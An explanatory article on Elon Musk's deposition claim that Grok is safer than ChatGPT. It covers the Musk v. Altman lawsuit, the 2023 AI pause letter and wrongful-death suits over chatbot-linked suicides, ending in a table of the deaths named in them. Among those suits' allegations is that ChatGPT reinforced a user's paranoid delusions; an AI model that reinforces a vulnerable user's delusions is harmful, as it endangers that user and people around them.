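# Elon Musk's deposition claim that Grok is safer than ChatGPT

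## What was Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about?

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in California. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and was one of its largest early donors. He accused two of his co-founders, Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and Greg Brockman (its president), of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in that business, for helping them. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and OpenAI won in May because Musk had sued too late.

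Musk also competes with OpenAI. In 2023 he founded xAI, which makes Grok, a chatbot and image generator built into the social network X. Grok does much the same job as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A person types a question or remark, and a program trained on enormous amounts of text writes a reply. In September 2025, Musk said in sworn questioning for the lawsuit that xAI prioritizes safety more than OpenAI does and that nobody had died by suicide because of Grok.

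The company behind Grok, called xAI in the court papers, has since changed its owner and its name. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI's share of the combined company at $250 billion (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). It became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). On October 4, Musk posted that he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026).

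### From charity to company

The best short history of the dispute comes from the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In January 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026) begins with facts that were mostly undisputed, though the two sides disagreed about what those facts meant.

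Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The founders wanted someone other than Google to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match or outdo people at nearly all mental work. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to make it open source (free for others to inspect and use), and that nobody would run the organisation for private gain. They also agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement."

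Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the judge. That included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Other sources give different totals, such as about $45 million in Fortune (2025).

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it. In September 2017 Musk told the others to commit to the nonprofit or do something on their own, and said he would stop funding them until they did. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie." The judge thought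 a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive, but did not find that there was one. In March 2024 OpenAI published old emails in which, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*, Musk himself had supported making it a for-profit company.

Musk left OpenAI's board on February 20, 2018, but continued to pay its rent. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that capped investors' returns. Returns had to pass $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remainder. OpenAI then moved nearly all of its intellectual property and all of its employees to the for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out.

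The outcome of the case later depended on how much Musk knew about this and when. Altman sent him a draft of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. After the story reached the press, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020 he complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either the size of the profit ceiling or that the nonprofit had handed over almost everything it had.

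Musk first sued in February 2024, in a California state court, for breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in someone else's interest), among other claims. He asked the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public and to make Altman give up money earned from the alleged wrongs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. He withdrew that suit in June without explanation, the day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it, and filed the federal case in August (Fortune, 2024).

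In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case went on, but she offered a quick trial. In April OpenAI countersued Musk for unfair competition and interfering with its business prospects, arguing that he wanted to slow down a rival. He had already made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but OpenAI turned it down. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and Microsoft took a 27% stake in it. The nonprofit stayed in control, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

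### What Musk claimed, and what he asked for

Musk's *Complaint* (2024) had fifteen counts, including fraud, breach of contract and racketeering. Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) had twenty-one, and added xAI's grievances as a competitor. The judge postponed the competition claims and OpenAI's countersuit to a later phase. She let Musk's fraud claims go forward in January 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that by the eve of the trial his case had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

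A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the example of a hospital, where a donation "to support medical research" creates a trust but one for the hospital's general purposes does not. So it mattered a great deal whether Musk had attached terms to his $38 million. He said his terms were that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had simply given money to a charity whose mission he liked, and that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence could support either side and left the question for trial.

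Unjust enrichment is a looser idea, in which a defendant has received a benefit at the plaintiff's expense and it would be unfair to keep it. Musk claimed that he and OpenAI had an unwritten agreement, and that OpenAI broke it but kept the benefit of his money.

Musk sued Microsoft for aiding and abetting the breach, which required him to show that Microsoft actually knew of it. His most striking evidence was an early 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Scott could not imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

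The sums were large because Musk's damages expert based them on OpenAI's present value, not just on the amount Musk had donated. He calculated what fraction of OpenAI's early resources had come from Musk, adjusted it, and applied it to that value. Local News Matters, covering a hearing in March 2026, put the result at up to $134 billion, while Courthouse News gave $150 billion during the trial. OpenAI objected that the method had no scientific basis.

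Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands, asking that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm and that Altman be removed from the board. Musk's *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) described the suit as an effort to stop private interests from taking over a public charity. OpenAI called the late change a "legal ambush."

### How the case reached a verdict

In a deposition in an American civil case, lawyers question a witness under oath outside court before trial, and a reporter records every word. Either side can use the transcript later, and the opposing side usually reads it for admissions. Musk testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", which helped OpenAI argue that he should have sued years earlier.

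Before trial, lawyers can also file motions in limine, which ask the judge to keep evidence out of the trial. At the March hearing, Gonzalez Rogers excluded evidence of Musk's alleged ketamine use, largely because OpenAI had not tied it to any particular decision, but allowed testimony that he had been at the Burning Man festival during some of the relevant period. A more serious dispute concerned Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk had hired as an expert. OpenAI wanted to stop him from telling jurors that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. Its lawyer said the idea had no scientific basis and might frighten them. The judge said she would look at the matter again.

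The nine jurors who heard the case were an advisory jury, so their verdict did not bind the judge. She adopted it the same day.

The jury decided the case on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period can start when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Since he filed in August 2024, he needed the jury to believe that he could not reasonably have known of the breach before August 2021, or of the enrichment before August 2022. He said he learned the true extent of the alleged wrongdoing only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. After about two hours, the jury disagreed. It did not rule on the merits, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so the verdict leaves open whether OpenAI broke a promise to him.

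### Why safety came into a case about a charity

Musk's lawsuit was formally about money and promises, and neither of the two conditions he said he had attached to his donations concerned safety. But he had linked the case to safety from the start. In his 2024 complaint, he alleged that Altman and Brockman had drawn him in by promising a "safer, more open course" than the profit-driven technology giants would take, and that Altman had assured him a nonprofit would keep its focus on safety. In the 2025 version, he contrasted OpenAI's conduct with that of a charity "committed to safety and transparency above profit", a passage quoted in MLex's *Musk files second amended US complaint against Microsoft, OpenAI* (2025).

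The argument is roughly that advanced AI could do enormous harm, and preventing it takes time and money. A company that owes its investors a return is under pressure to release products quickly and earn from them, so it will tend to neglect caution when caution is expensive. A nonprofit has no such investors, so removing the nonprofit structure deprives the public of a protection as well as a charity. Musk put it more starkly on the witness stand, arguing that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

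OpenAI's lawyers replied that xAI is a for-profit company too, which Musk acknowledged in his testimony. OpenAI (2025) had already noted in its countersuit that xAI was a public benefit corporation, the same general form that OpenAI's own business took later that year. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked the jurors in closing arguments why Musk had not set up xAI as an open-source nonprofit if he believed that AGI belonged in one.

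xAI's profit motive weakens Musk's safety argument much more than his charity claim. On the charity claim, he could say that OpenAI broke promises to its donors, while xAI had made none. But if the profit motive makes an AI company dangerous, it should make xAI dangerous too, unless xAI is more careful than OpenAI. Musk said under oath in September 2025 that xAI was more careful.

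## What did Musk say in the deposition, and how did it become public?

News outlets quoted Musk as saying, "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT." TechCrunch reported the quote on February 27, 2026, about five months after he testified. He also claimed more broadly in the deposition that xAI prioritizes safety more than OpenAI does. Reporters paraphrased that claim, so its exact wording is less certain.

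Musk made the remark while a lawyer was questioning him about an open letter he had signed in March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The lawyer almost certainly worked for one of the defendants, because lawyers mainly use depositions to question the other side's witnesses. The best-known accounts of Musk's answer leave out the lawyer's name and the exact question. The wording of the question matters because the lawyer may have prompted the remark by asking Musk to compare the two companies, whereas if the lawyer asked only about the letter, Musk brought up the deaths himself.

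Two versions of Musk's sentence circulate, one with "they have" and one with "they did". The "they have" version is better supported, since it appears in both Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI's safety record in deposition, defends xAI's Grok* (2026) and The Hans India's *Musk Accuses OpenAI of Safety Lapses, Says Grok Has 'Cleaner Track Record'*, and it fits the grammar of the first half of the sentence. The phrase "cleaner track record" in The Hans India's headline is not in the sentence the newspaper quotes from Musk, and it reads like an editor's summary.

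### Three claims in one answer

Musk's testimony on this point contains three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- xAI puts safety first more than OpenAI does.
- Nobody has killed themselves because of Grok.
- People have killed themselves because of ChatGPT.

The claim about priorities is the vaguest. A company might show that it puts safety first by spending money on it, testing its models thoroughly before release, publishing the results, or delaying a product that fails, and it could do well on one of these and badly on another. At the trial seven months later, Musk made the claim harder to defend. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk." He agreed that xAI suffered from that risk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*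 (2026). He could still argue that xAI manages the risk better.

The claim about Grok is a universal negative, so one counterexample would refute it, but no number of safe users could prove it. A death that nobody had connected with a chatbot would not be counted. The claim about ChatGPT would be true if there were a single well-established case, or two if the plural is read literally.

Both claims about suicide depend on the words "because of". A chatbot may have made no difference to someone who talked to it about suicide and then died, or it may have made a large difference to someone already in serious trouble. Musk did not explain how much a chatbot would have to contribute for a death to count. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to both products, rather than count every death that followed a conversation with ChatGPT but require proof of causation for Grok.

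Musk could be right about both chatbots and still be wrong about the companies' priorities. A careful company with a very large number of users may see more deaths than a careless company with few users. And xAI could in principle care more about safety than OpenAI does even if somebody had died because of Grok.

### What Musk could have known

Musk said "apparently" about ChatGPT but used no such qualifier about Grok. The word suggests he was repeating something he had read or heard. That is probably the case, because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and had no inside knowledge of its users or the complaints against it.

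Musk's testimony adds nothing to the evidence that ChatGPT has caused deaths. Under the federal rules of evidence, an ordinary witness can testify only about matters they have personal knowledge of, and repeating a news report under oath does not meet that requirement. In March 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded the parts of a former OpenAI director's deposition testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article, because the article was hearsay and remained hearsay when a witness was asked about it.

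By September 2025, Musk could have heard about a lawsuit against OpenAI. In late August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had sued the company over his death, and his father spoke about it to a Senate subcommittee in September. The suit was widely reported, but no court had ruled on its allegations. Musk's "apparently" was therefore fair, though "they have" was stronger than a single untested lawsuit could justify.

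Some later accounts make Musk's evidence look stronger than it was. The Hans India wrote that he was referring to the lawsuits "currently facing OpenAI", and an automatically generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), also says he cited ongoing lawsuits. There were several suits over deaths by February 2026, but most dated from November 2025 or later, so Musk could not have been referring to those in September.

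Musk was better placed to know about Grok than about ChatGPT, because as the head of xAI he would presumably have heard if a family had sued the company or made a serious complaint. But he would have heard only about the cases that reached xAI, so the most he could safely have sworn to was that he knew of no suicide because of Grok. He said instead that there had been none, a claim that needed a qualifier more than his claim about ChatGPT did.

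### How the transcript came out

Lawyers in federal cases do not normally file a deposition with the court when they take it. They keep the transcript until they want to use it, usually by attaching pages to a motion. The public can then read those pages unless the judge seals them. Testimony can therefore stay private for months and then become public because of a dispute about something else.

OpenAI used Musk's testimony as early as October 17, 2025, in its motion for summary judgment. OpenAI (2025) wrote that Musk, "pressed under oath" to support his contract claim, had offered "no facts, only evasion". The passage meant to show this is blacked out in the public copy. Much more evidence was public by mid-January, when the journalist Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, described reading thousands of pages of unsealed material. The remark about Grok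 attracted wide attention only at the end of February.

Musk's lawyers filed a series of motions in limine late on Tuesday, February 24, and OpenAI filed its own, according to Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026). MLex's *Musk files motions in limine seeking to limit scope of California trial* (2026) reported the next day that one of Musk's motions sought to keep out information about xAI's practices. According to the judge's later ruling, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Musk wanted to exclude all documents and testimony about xAI's business and competitive practices, its bid for OpenAI's assets, and Grok. He argued that they were irrelevant and would unfairly prejudice the jury. His lawyers attached fourteen exhibits, including deposition testimony.

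The most likely explanation is that Musk's own lawyers put the remark on the public record when they filed the motion about Grok, which showed the judge what they wanted to keep from the jury. The timing and subject both fit, but this is an inference. Gonzalez Rogers did not say whose testimony was attached. Musk filed four other motions, including one about his personal life, which his deposition had also covered. OpenAI could also have attached pages from the deposition to one of its own filings.

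If the inference is right, Musk's side may have wanted to exclude the remark, even though it praised his own product, because it invited a response. Under the judge's ruling, if one side "opens the door" to a subject, the other side can ask her to reconsider what she has excluded. A jury that heard Musk say Grok was safer might then have heard a good deal about Grok that he would have preferred to leave out. The motion mostly failed, and the judge declined to exclude the attached testimony on the grounds Musk had given.

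Several reports at the end of February got the trial date wrong. The Hans India, for example, said the trial might begin "next month", meaning March, but that schedule had been out of date for about six weeks. On January 7 the judge still had the trial scheduled for March 30, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). By January 16 Heath was giving the date as April 27, and the next day Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) also put it in late April.

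### The $100 million donation, and other testimony

In 2023, Musk wrote on X that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI. He accepted in the deposition that this figure was mistaken, according to TechCrunch, which gave the total in his amended complaint as $44.8 million. Koenig (2025), in *Musk Doubles Down After OpenAI Drops For-Profit Transition*, likewise reported that the complaint put his contributions at nearly $45 million. At trial, Musk gave the same total as the judge had: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

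In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI cited its tax filings and said it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from all donors between 2016 and 2020. Of that total, $38 million is about 29% and $44.8 million is about a third. If Musk had given $100 million, his share would have been three quarters.

It is not clear why the two lower figures differ by almost $7 million. One guess is that one figure counts what Musk paid out and the other counts what reached OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk did not give it cash directly. He gave to two donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity where the donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can afterwards only recommend where the money should go. He also gave to YC, part of the startup investor Y Combinator, which collected tax-deductible gifts on OpenAI's behalf. Another guess is that the two figures treat non-cash contributions,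 which Musk also claimed to have made, differently.

OpenAI used the same facts to argue that Musk had no standing to sue over what it later did with the money, because he had given up control of it when he gave it to the intermediaries. The case still went to trial.

Musk's damages expert attributed between 50% and 75% of OpenAI's value to his contributions, much more than his share of the donations over those five years. In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the expert based this range on four things: Musk's share of the funding up to his departure in 2018, the stake the founders had considered giving him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his nonmonetary contributions. Musk also cited his nonmonetary contributions at trial. When Savitt pressed him about a $1 billion pledge, he spoke of his reputation and ideas and said of OpenAI, "Without me, it would not exist."

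(Accounts of that pledge differ as well. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, at its launch in 2015, had said Musk committed to giving as much as $1 billion eventually. OpenAI's own motion attributes the commitment to its donors as a group.)

Musk's $100 million figure is a reason for caution about numbers he gives from memory or in passing, though it doesn't show whether he was right about Grok. He had publicly overstated his own donations by a factor of more than two when he could have checked the records, and deaths among the users of two chatbots are much harder to count than donations.

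Other parts of the deposition concerned the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's future. One of OpenAI's lawyers, William Frentzen, told the judge that Musk could not recall whether he had taken ketamine during key periods of those talks, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. Soon after the deposition, on October 9, 2025, Musk dropped his contract claim and pursued unjust enrichment instead. OpenAI attributed this to his poor answers under oath, but those answers are blacked out in the public motion, so readers cannot check that explanation against them.

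Musk also said that OpenAI was founded because he worried about Google's power over AI and thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take the dangers seriously enough. He told the jury something similar in April, saying he had wanted to prevent companies like Google from having sole control of the technology's future. The worry about Google fits the founders' stated aims in 2015, but the account of Page's attitude depends on Musk's memory of private conversations.

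When asked about artificial general intelligence, Musk said only that it "has a risk". Few people on either side would have disputed that. It was a mild statement for Musk, who had signed a much stronger letter in March 2023.

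## Why was Musk asked about the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development?

OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that Musk's concern for safety had also served his business. On March 9, 2023, he incorporated a company that would compete with OpenAI. Within three weeks, and before announcing the company, he signed an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training of any model more powerful than OpenAI's newest. He made his remark about suicides while being questioned about this letter. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, raised the letter again at the trial, where Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Musk's financial motives were relevant.

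### What the signatories wanted

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated March 22, though most press coverage came on March 29. The institute campaigns for controls on AI and other dangerous technologies, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Fortune (2023). Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015.

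The signatories called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on March 14. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that labs followed them. Labs could continue to work on weaker systems and sell existing products.

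The signatories wanted a pause mainly because AI labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could reliably control. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control over civilization. They thought such decisions should not belong to "unelected tech leaders", a description that applies to Musk at least as much as to Altman. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to agree to limits on the growth of computing power, and said that point had come.

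More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29, and the count has since reached 31,810. A few of the early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to publish it, and some people maliciously added other people's names.

Musk did not write the letter. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote it in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom Musk later hired for the trial. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. So unless the institute's account is wrong, Musk did not help choose GPT-4 as the limit.

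(The same FAQ mentions a news report about someone who died by suicide after talking to what the institute called a "GPT clone". People were therefore connecting chatbots with suicide in the week the letter came out. Whether Musk had that in mind in his deposition is anyone's guess.)

### xAI's first months

Musk's company took shape over the same weeks:

- In late February 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that Musk had approached researchers about starting a lab to rival OpenAI.
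- On March 9, Musk incorporated X.AI in Nevada. The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) gives that date from a copy of the state filing. Musk was the sole director, and the company authorized 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.
- By April 12, Musk had hired Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss from Google's AI lab DeepMind, as Orosa (2023), in *Elon Musk Sets Up AI Project for Twitter*, reported. He had also bought about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI companies use for training.
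- On April 14, the Nevada filing came to light, according to ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023).
- On July 12, Musk announced xAI.
- In November, xAI released the first version of Grok.

The incorporation date is reliable, since several outlets took it from the filing. The date of the chip purchase is much less certain. The figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Business Insider, and the reports in April said only that Musk had bought the chips "recently", so he may have ordered them before or after he signed the letter. The chips were also for a project at Twitter, which Musk owned, and were going to one of its two remaining data centers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*. Twitter and X.AI were formally separate companies, but Musk ran both, so the distinction hardly matters to the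 question of his motives.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI set out its version in the countersuit of April 2025. It is an argument by one side in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on it. It goes roughly like this:

1. When Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, he predicted that it would fail without him. He put its chance of staying relevant, without a dramatic change, at "0%".
2. ChatGPT and GPT-4 proved him wrong, and he decided to build a competitor.
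3. He incorporated xAI in March 2023 without announcing it.
4. Days later he "noisily supported" a halt to work on anything more advanced than GPT-4. A halt would have held OpenAI in place while everyone else, and Musk in particular, caught up.
5. A few weeks after that, his personal lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI. The lawyer presented this as the concern of a former donor and director, and did not mention the new company.
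6. Musk used the months before July to recruit researchers by promising them a rival to OpenAI.

The conclusion is that Musk's concern for safety was at least partly a commercial tactic, as OpenAI also says of his lawsuit.

The allegation about the documents is in some ways more damaging than the one about the letter. Musk was one of more than a thousand people who signed the letter, which was addressed to the whole industry, but he requested the documents from OpenAI alone. OpenAI might well have refused had it known that he was building a competitor. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Musk gained something definite by keeping quiet, while it is harder to say what he gained from the letter.

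At trial, Savitt made a broader version of the argument. According to Axios, he implied over hours of questioning that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. OpenAI could support this with correspondence from the 2017 talks about a for-profit company, in which Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". Sutskever replied that the founders had wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him, despite saying he didn't want it in the end.

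### Musk's answers

In the deposition, Musk denied signing the letter because of his new company. He signed because "it seemed like a good idea", according to Powered by AI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'* (2026), which reprints TechCrunch's report. Like many other signatories, he wanted "to urge caution with AI development". He also wanted people to prioritize safety.

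On April 30, 2026, Savitt asked Musk in court why he had not disclosed that he was starting xAI. Musk replied that the pause letter was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*.

Under oath in September, Musk had presented the letter as a serious plea, but in April he made it sound like a formality. The answers are compatible because the lawyers had asked him different questions, first why he signed and then why he kept quiet about xAI. His second answer is true, since nobody who signs an open letter has a legal duty to list their business plans, but it doesn't explain why he kept quiet. People who read the letter in March 2023 would probably have given his name less weight, or at least a different weight, had they known that he had founded an AI company that month.

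Musk almost certainly signed the letter after he incorporated xAI, although The Verge wrote in its trial coverage that he signed shortly before. If he had signed before, he would have had no company to disclose. The incorporation filing is from March 9, and the letter names GPT-4 and cites OpenAI's technical report on it. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, so Musk could not have signed the finished text until at least five days after he founded the company.

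### Sincerity or strategy?

We can infer very little about Musk's motives from his signature alone, because someone honestly afraid of AI would have signed, and so would someone who wanted to slow down a competitor. Most of the other signatories were not developing a rival to ChatGPT. Bengio, for instance, signed as the scientific director of an academic institute in Quebec, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). This shows that the letter was not a front for Musk's interests, but not why he signed it himself.

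Musk's silence about xAI is better evidence for OpenAI's account, because the tactic OpenAI describes works best if nobody knows about the company. But founders often keep a new company quiet for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting competitors to bid for the same engineers. The secret was also poorly kept, since The Information had reported on his recruiting a month before the letter came out and the filing was public about two weeks afterwards.

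A pause would probably have given Musk only a small advantage. The letter left labs free to train systems up to the level of GPT-4, so a newcomer could have worked at full speed for six months while OpenAI, which was already there, could not train a successor. That fits OpenAI's account well. However, Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the company would have given up little for part of those six months. xAI did not release its first model until November, and by its own published test results that model was weaker than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute had argued, in response to a worry about foreign countries, that six months was too short for others to catch up. This seems to have been true of xAI too.

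These facts also make it hard to judge Musk's sincerity by xAI's conduct in 2023. xAI does not appear to have paused then or since. But the letter did not apply to models as weak as xAI's first one, so Musk could support and obey it without giving anything up.

xAI's later conduct is more informative. According to OpenAI, it built a supercomputer with 100,000 chips in three months, ten times the number in the reported Twitter purchase, and Musk was planning another tenfold expansion. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was well beyond GPT-4. This broke no promise, since the six months were long over. But the letter's case for stopping at GPT-4 was that nobody had yet agreed on audited safety rules for anything stronger. The industry still had no such rules in 2025, and Musk went ahead anyway. At the trial, Gonzalez Rogers remarked to his lawyers that despite the risks he described,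 he was creating a company "in the exact same space", as Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported.

When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well instead. This position is coherent. If one lab stops alone, the others carry on and the lab that stopped loses its influence, which is why the signatories asked for a pause that covered everyone. The Future of Life Institute thought that the leaders of the big labs felt much the same way, and would welcome a pause but were afraid of falling behind. But every lab can use this reasoning to justify going as fast as the others, and a person with purely commercial motives would say the same thing.

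Musk's record before 2023 counts in his favour. He helped found and fund OpenAI, and he paid for safety research at the institute eight years before he signed its letter, when he had no chatbot to sell. He also testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety, so that account, unlike the donations, may rest on Musk's word alone.

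Private messages would be stronger evidence than any of this. OpenAI's case would be nearly proven if Musk had written to a colleague in March 2023 that a pause would give xAI more time. It would mostly fail if he had told the institute about his company and offered to bind it to the pause. The Verge's account of Savitt's questions on the letter mentions neither kind of message.

Musk probably had two motives for signing the letter. He had worried about AI for years, and he also wanted to help build it, preferably as the person in charge. It is fair to criticize him for not disclosing xAI, but there is little evidence that he signed in order to hold OpenAI back. In either case, he had a commercial interest in how people compared xAI's safety with OpenAI's, and that interest was far larger by the time of his deposition than it had been in 2023. His claim that xAI was the more careful company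 is therefore weak evidence on its own.

### What came of the letter

The pause did not happen. No major lab announced one, and no government imposed one.

The Future of Life Institute claimed that the letter had some early effects. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, used it to press member states to adopt its principles on AI ethics. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT, though the institute did not say the letter had caused this. The more lasting effect was probably on public debate. Because so many well-known researchers had signed the letter, it became harder to dismiss as science fiction the idea that AI might be catastrophically dangerous.

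In September 2025, the month of Musk's deposition, the institute went further and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

The heads of the labs have also moved closer to the letter's position. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI models more capable. Altman wrote that he agreed, and Musk posted, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

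Musk's post is some evidence that his support for a slowdown in 2023 was more than a passing tactic, and this time everybody knew that he owned an AI company. But the post was only three words on X, required no sacrifice from him, and didn't commit his company to anything. Holding back a model that xAI was able to train would be stronger evidence, and the 2023 letter never required him to do that.

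## What is known about suicides linked to ChatGPT?

Families have alleged in lawsuits that ChatGPT contributed to at least nine suicides. OpenAI denies causing the deaths. As of early December 2026, no court had found that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, and no jury appears to have heard any of the cases.

### What was public when Musk testified

The best-known case in September 2025 was *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, had filed in San Francisco that August. Their *Complaint* has seven claims, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and names Sam Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

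Newspapers had reported two other deaths. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, had used ChatGPT for months for mental-health support before she died by suicide in February 2025, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On'* (2026) recounts. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote about it in the New York Times that August. Reiley complained that the chatbot had made it easier for Sophie to hide how bad things were, but did not accuse it of killing her.

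Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported on Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family's lawyers later alleged that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

Musk could have read about three suicides, only one of which had led to a lawsuit. In one of the other two cases, the person who knew the case best had not gone as far as Musk did in his claim.

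### The lawsuits since then

On November 6, 2025, two legal groups, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concerned suicides. The other three plaintiffs were alive and said that ChatGPT had harmed their mental health. More suits followed, and by October 2026 families had sued over at least these deaths:

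| Who died | Who sued | When |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | His parents | August 2025 |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | His father | November 2025 |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | His parents | November 2025 |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | His mother | November 2025 |
| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | His wife | November 2025 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | His estate and, separately, his mother's | December 2025 |
| Austin Gordon, 40 | His mother | January 2026 |
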